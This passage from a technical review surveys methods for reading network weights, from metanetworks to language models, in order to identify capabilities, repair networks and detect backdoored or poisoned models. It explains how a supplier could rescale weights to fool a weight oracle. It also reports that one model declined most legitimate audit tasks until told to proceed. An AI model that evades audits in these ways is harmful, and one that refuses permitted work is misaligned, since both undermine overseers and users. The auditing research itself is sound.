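| Vision transformer, DINO | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |

StatNN's accuracy on the transformers was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned almost nothing about them. It had ranked networks well by accuracy, but its coarse weight statistics evidently don't show which classes a network can recognize.

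In a second experiment, ProbeX read versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on a few pictures of one kind of object. It learned to map their weights to the same space as CLIP, a model that represents text as lists of numbers. A user can then compare a generator's weights with the name of any object, including objects that none of the training networks were fine-tuned on. With 30 such new categories, the best match was right 89.8% of the time. With 150 categories, in a version of the experiment with fewer training networks per category, it was right 50.5% of the time. The metanetworks in earlier sections could only choose from answers fixed in advance.

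Horwitz and colleagues also tried the graph approach of Kofinas and colleagues on one layer of the image classifiers, but it performed close to chance. This is weak evidence against equivariant readers, because the graph version had to be small to fit on a 24 GB GPU, and a single layer leaves out most of the connections a graph is meant to capture. H-GMN and UWE, which handle networks of this size, came later.

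ProbeX can't read networks from an unfamiliar tree. H-GMN also struggled with an unseen backbone, so building in symmetry doesn't solve this problem. Unlike ProbeX's design, equivariance does protect against a supplier who deliberately reorders neurons. An auditor with the ancestor's weights could perhaps restore the original order by matching neurons to the ancestor's, but this is untested for ProbeX.

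### Weight Oracles

A language model could in principle answer a wider range of questions about weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to read one-layer transformers of about 2,000 weights. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one token, labeled with the matrix it belongs to. This format does not make the language model treat two networks alike when they differ only in the order of their neurons.

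They first tried to teach the language model to simulate the small transformers by predicting a transformer's output from its weights and input. When the language model had to compute a whole feed-forward layer in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A reader that uses only the residual stream, not the layer's weights, scores 45.1%, so the language model had probably learned the same shortcut.

Kabra and colleagues then split the simulation into steps. The language model performed five matrix multiplications, one per pass, while ordinary code applied the activation functions and normalisation and added the results to the residual stream. The simulation was then right 99% of the time on new transformers. This is good evidence that a language model can take in weights accurately, but much weaker evidence that it can work out how a network's parts combine, since the code did that.

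For the second stage, they trained the language model to answer 17 fixed questions about a transformer's weights, such as whether it had dead neurons or unusually large attention weights. The training examples came from about 4,400 transformers, many with deliberate but harmless defects and none with a backdoor. To test the model, they combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each of 100 new transformers, half of them backdoored.

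On one common type of backdoor, the AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of poisoned transformers, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models were poisoned, an auditor using that threshold would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 198 clean models.

A harder test mixed four types of backdoor, including fainter ones and some trained to make standard weight statistics look normal. Overall AUROC fell to 0.81.

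| | AUROC on each of the four types |
|---|---|
| Weight Oracle | 0.889, 0.822, 0.744, 0.774 |
| Best hand-built statistic | 0.927, 0.802, 0.516, 0.445 |

The statistic beat the oracle on the type it suited best but fell to chance on two others, while the oracle stayed useful on all four. There were only about a dozen poisoned transformers of each type, so the individual figures are rough, and the networks were tiny. The result is still encouraging compared with detectors such as Z-PEFT's, which were trained on some backdoors and did much worse on certain unfamiliar ones.

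The oracle doesn't seem to work by simulating the transformer, since starting the second stage from the trained simulator lowered the overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. Many of the questions it is asked concern the size of weights or their singular values, which don't change when neurons are reordered, so a reader of these quantities gains little from built-in permutation symmetry.

A supplier could, however, use the general linear symmetry to mislead the oracle. For example, doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the transformer's function unchanged but changes the answer to a question about how large the value weights are. GMT-GL would not be affected because it reads the product of the two matrices.

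Kabra and colleagues did not compare the oracle with a smaller detector, equivariant or not, trained on the same harmless defects, so it is unclear how much the language model itself contributes.

### Weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could read and edit other networks' weights without being trained specifically to do so. Given a list of 17,253 weights from a network, it named the game the network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of that model's weights.

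Honnibal (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, that these two results came from very different procedures. In the first, Astra had only the numbers in its prompt. In the second, it could write and run Python code and run the language model on 50 batches of practice problems. The table separates the main experiments by procedure.

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
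|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car-driving network | 172,000 | Raw weights, one recorded failure | Success rate from 0% to 100% |
| Name a small text model's language | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 models |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed |
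| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python, runs on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5 at mathematics | 800 million | Python, 50 runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python, 50 runs | Failed |

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the results by how well the experiments measured them. The evidence is stronger for the repairs than for the identifications. The car network had failed in all 256 attempts, but after Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, it succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. The mathematics score comes from a standard benchmark. Three or four correct names are much weaker evidence, and random guessing would pick the sycophantic model in all three pairs one time in eight.

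Even for the well-measured repairs, the evidence is limited. The car result comes from one edit to one network. The language model often got stuck repeating itself, and Astra's edit reduced the share of answers that ran to the length limit from 93% to 33%. The edit did not add mathematical ability, and it was of little use to Gemma 3, which rarely loops. Astra also made only one attempt at each budget, and the mathematics score reached only 14.1% with 25 runs instead of 50.

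Goedecke (2026) adds in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that human researchers already know how to do this kind of repair. They compare a model's internal values on texts with and without the unwanted behaviour, find the weights that contribute most to the difference, and reduce them.

Astra's repairs are still relevant to learned editors such as H-GMN. These editors need a large collection of training networks, while Astra repaired single networks with no training examples, which is a large advantage when only one network needs fixing.

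### How much the first layer gives away

The games all took place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt told Astra whether each input represented the agent, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. Goedecke used three lines of Python to calculate the size of the 32 weights leaving each input and drew the results as a heatmap. The paddle appears as a row along the bottom of the Breakout heatmap, and the maze is visible in the Pac-Man one.

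Hidden-neuron symmetry hardly matters for this task. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same if the 32 neurons change places or flip signs. The inputs keep their order, so the map doesn't change either. A DWSNet has separate coefficients for each input and could learn the same map, but unlike Astra, it would need many labelled game networks to train on.

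Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiments in a three-day sprint. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 runs, and that both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. This drop rules out guessing from the prompt alone. It also means that the models used more than per-layer statistics, which shuffling doesn't change.

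They then trained networks on three games of their own. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to stay still. Astra found the nine mole holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but called the game Frogger and missed that the ship fired the bullets. It did better in one run on the third game, in which the player never leaves the middle row. There, it inferred from strong weights on the "up" and "down" actions that the player must be shooting.

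An audit would need to identify what the network does rather than where things are, and Astra usually failed to do that here.

Single successes can also mislead. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got the right answer for three games from a model that runs on a laptop. When Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 132 attempts across four games, it was right 50 times, which is better than chance but not reliable.

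### Familiar answers and unfamiliar networks

A language model has prior knowledge of common datasets and architectures, which can be mistaken for information read from the weights. To separate the two, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names.

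On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Claude identified the dataset and noticed that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 behaved alike. These are the vehicle classes in the dataset's standard order. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group in its new place but still named the outputs by the standard order, so it identified the output for automobiles as deer. Its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

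Claude mistook a satellite-picture classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. It labelled the output for trees "frog" because a green feature favoured that output. Its arithmetic was often good, though. For example, it worked out from one network's normalisation values that the network had received only about three training updates.

Most of these tests were single runs, and Ahmed didn't test Astra. Reordering the classes would also mislead equivariant metanetworks that label inputs and outputs by position, because they rightly treat output order as meaningful. But a metanetwork trained on a known zoo can't default to famous datasets it learned about elsewhere. Its mistakes come from its training set, which an auditor can inspect.

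### Reading programs and finding poison

Goworek and colleagues also asked language models to explain a network fully. The network plays Breakout, and Astra had written it without training. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 independently translated its weights back into Python. They used code to analyse the weights but did not run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

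This is a better result than the Tracr decompilers achieved on compiled transformers, and it needed no training set. But the network was another easy case, because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and Astra had designed its neurons as on-off switches. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights. On handwritten digits, which no short program classifies well, Astra's networks were right only 50% of the time, while simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82% of the time.

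In a test closer to an audit, Astra received the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters and was told that one was poisoned. It could read the files but not run code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the poison was added by further training at the end. Guessing would do at least as well as 7 of 10 about 17% of the time.

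Astra also picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases. But when one adapter contained a backdoor with a trigger, it did no better than guessing, with 13 of 32 correct at one setting and 17 of 32 at another. In these audits, it never identified the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do.

These tasks were also easier than ordinary detection because Astra only had to pick the bad one from each pair. H-GMN's detectors classified ResNets one at a time, almost perfectly, but they had been trained on labelled examples of the same attacks. The tests differ too much to rank the two approaches.

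### A calculator matters more than the weights

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated reading from computing in a more controlled way. They trained small tanh networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. Some networks had learned a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, or only when two values are both high. Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitates it. Astra succeeded if the formula contained the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its true strength.

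Astra worked under three conditions: with the weights in its prompt and no tools, with a calculator loaded with the weights (*white box*), and with a calculator that could only return the network's predictions (*black box*).

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator, white box | Calculator, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
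| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra's results became unreliable without tools at 3,457 weights. In three attempts at the same network, its estimate of one relationship's strength ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true value. Astra wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it worked out how the network behaves near one typical patient and assumed that the same slopes held everywhere.

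With the calculator, it found the relationship every time and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without the relationship. Having the weights made no measurable difference. Its estimates of the relationship's strength ranged from 0.85 to 1.11 times the true value overall, and from 0.97 to 1.10 times in the black-box runs.

Liu and Yang also tested symmetry directly by reordering the hidden neurons, and flipping the signs of half of them, in two networks with 105 weights each. This changes every weight but not the function. Astra, without tools, found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, with one estimate going from 2.35 to 2.44 and the other from 1.72 to 1.71. A metanetwork with the right symmetries would give identical answers by design. The test shows that a reader can handle these symmetries without having them built in, provided it can work out the function,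 but two tiny networks don't establish that Astra would remain consistent on larger ones.

The calculator largely removes the issue, for the same reason that probes do. In effect, Astra was a probing method that chose its own probes and adjusted them as it went. Kahana and colleagues had suggested such adaptive probes for future work.

The same approach found a harmful bias. One network was trained on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so its predicted odds of death for this group were about a fifth of the correct value. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs, again whether or not it had the weights. It raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network.

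A simple script that tried combinations of patient characteristics also found the group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang designed the script knowing what form the bias took, whereas Astra designed its own search.

These networks suit black-box methods, however. They have at most 20 inputs, and so at most 190 pairs of inputs, and the planted relationships affect many ordinary patients. A backdoor that depends on an exact combination of many inputs could remain undetected after any practical number of queries. The study contains no backdoor, so it can't show that weights are useless for finding one.

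Repair was the hardest task and the only one that required changing the weights. Astra had to raise the biased group's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of death) by 1.6 without changing other patients' log-odds. With the calculator, it raised the group's by 1.48 to 1.49 but changed other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A script that turned one neuron into a switch for the group did slightly better, raising the group's log-odds by 1.51 and changing other patients' by 0.13, and it took 0.2 seconds.

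The wording of the instructions also mattered. With a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang told it to choose the most sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. A trained metanetwork always returns an answer, which is more convenient but hides cases where the question is badly posed.

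### Missing comparisons

ProbeGen's tests against NG-T are the only successful direct comparison among these studies. Kabra and colleagues, Goworek and colleagues, and Liu and Yang did not test an equivariant metanetwork, so their results can't show whether a language model reads weights better or worse than one.

The poisoned ResNet-18s from *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* would make a good common test, with every method facing the same unfamiliar attack. H-GMN would read the weights, ProbeGen would query the networks, and a language model would have a calculator with or without access to the weights. The language model couldn't read such a network as text, since 11 million weights would fill at least 11 million tokens. It would have to choose what to compute, and might well choose the same statistics as StatNN.

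The comparison would include running time. Astra's calculator runs took a median of 13 minutes per network. At that rate, checking a million public models one after another would take about 25 years, whereas a trained H-GMN edits a ResNet in a fraction of a second. A language model could also use a trained metanetwork as a tool to screen many networks quickly, then investigate the suspicious ones.
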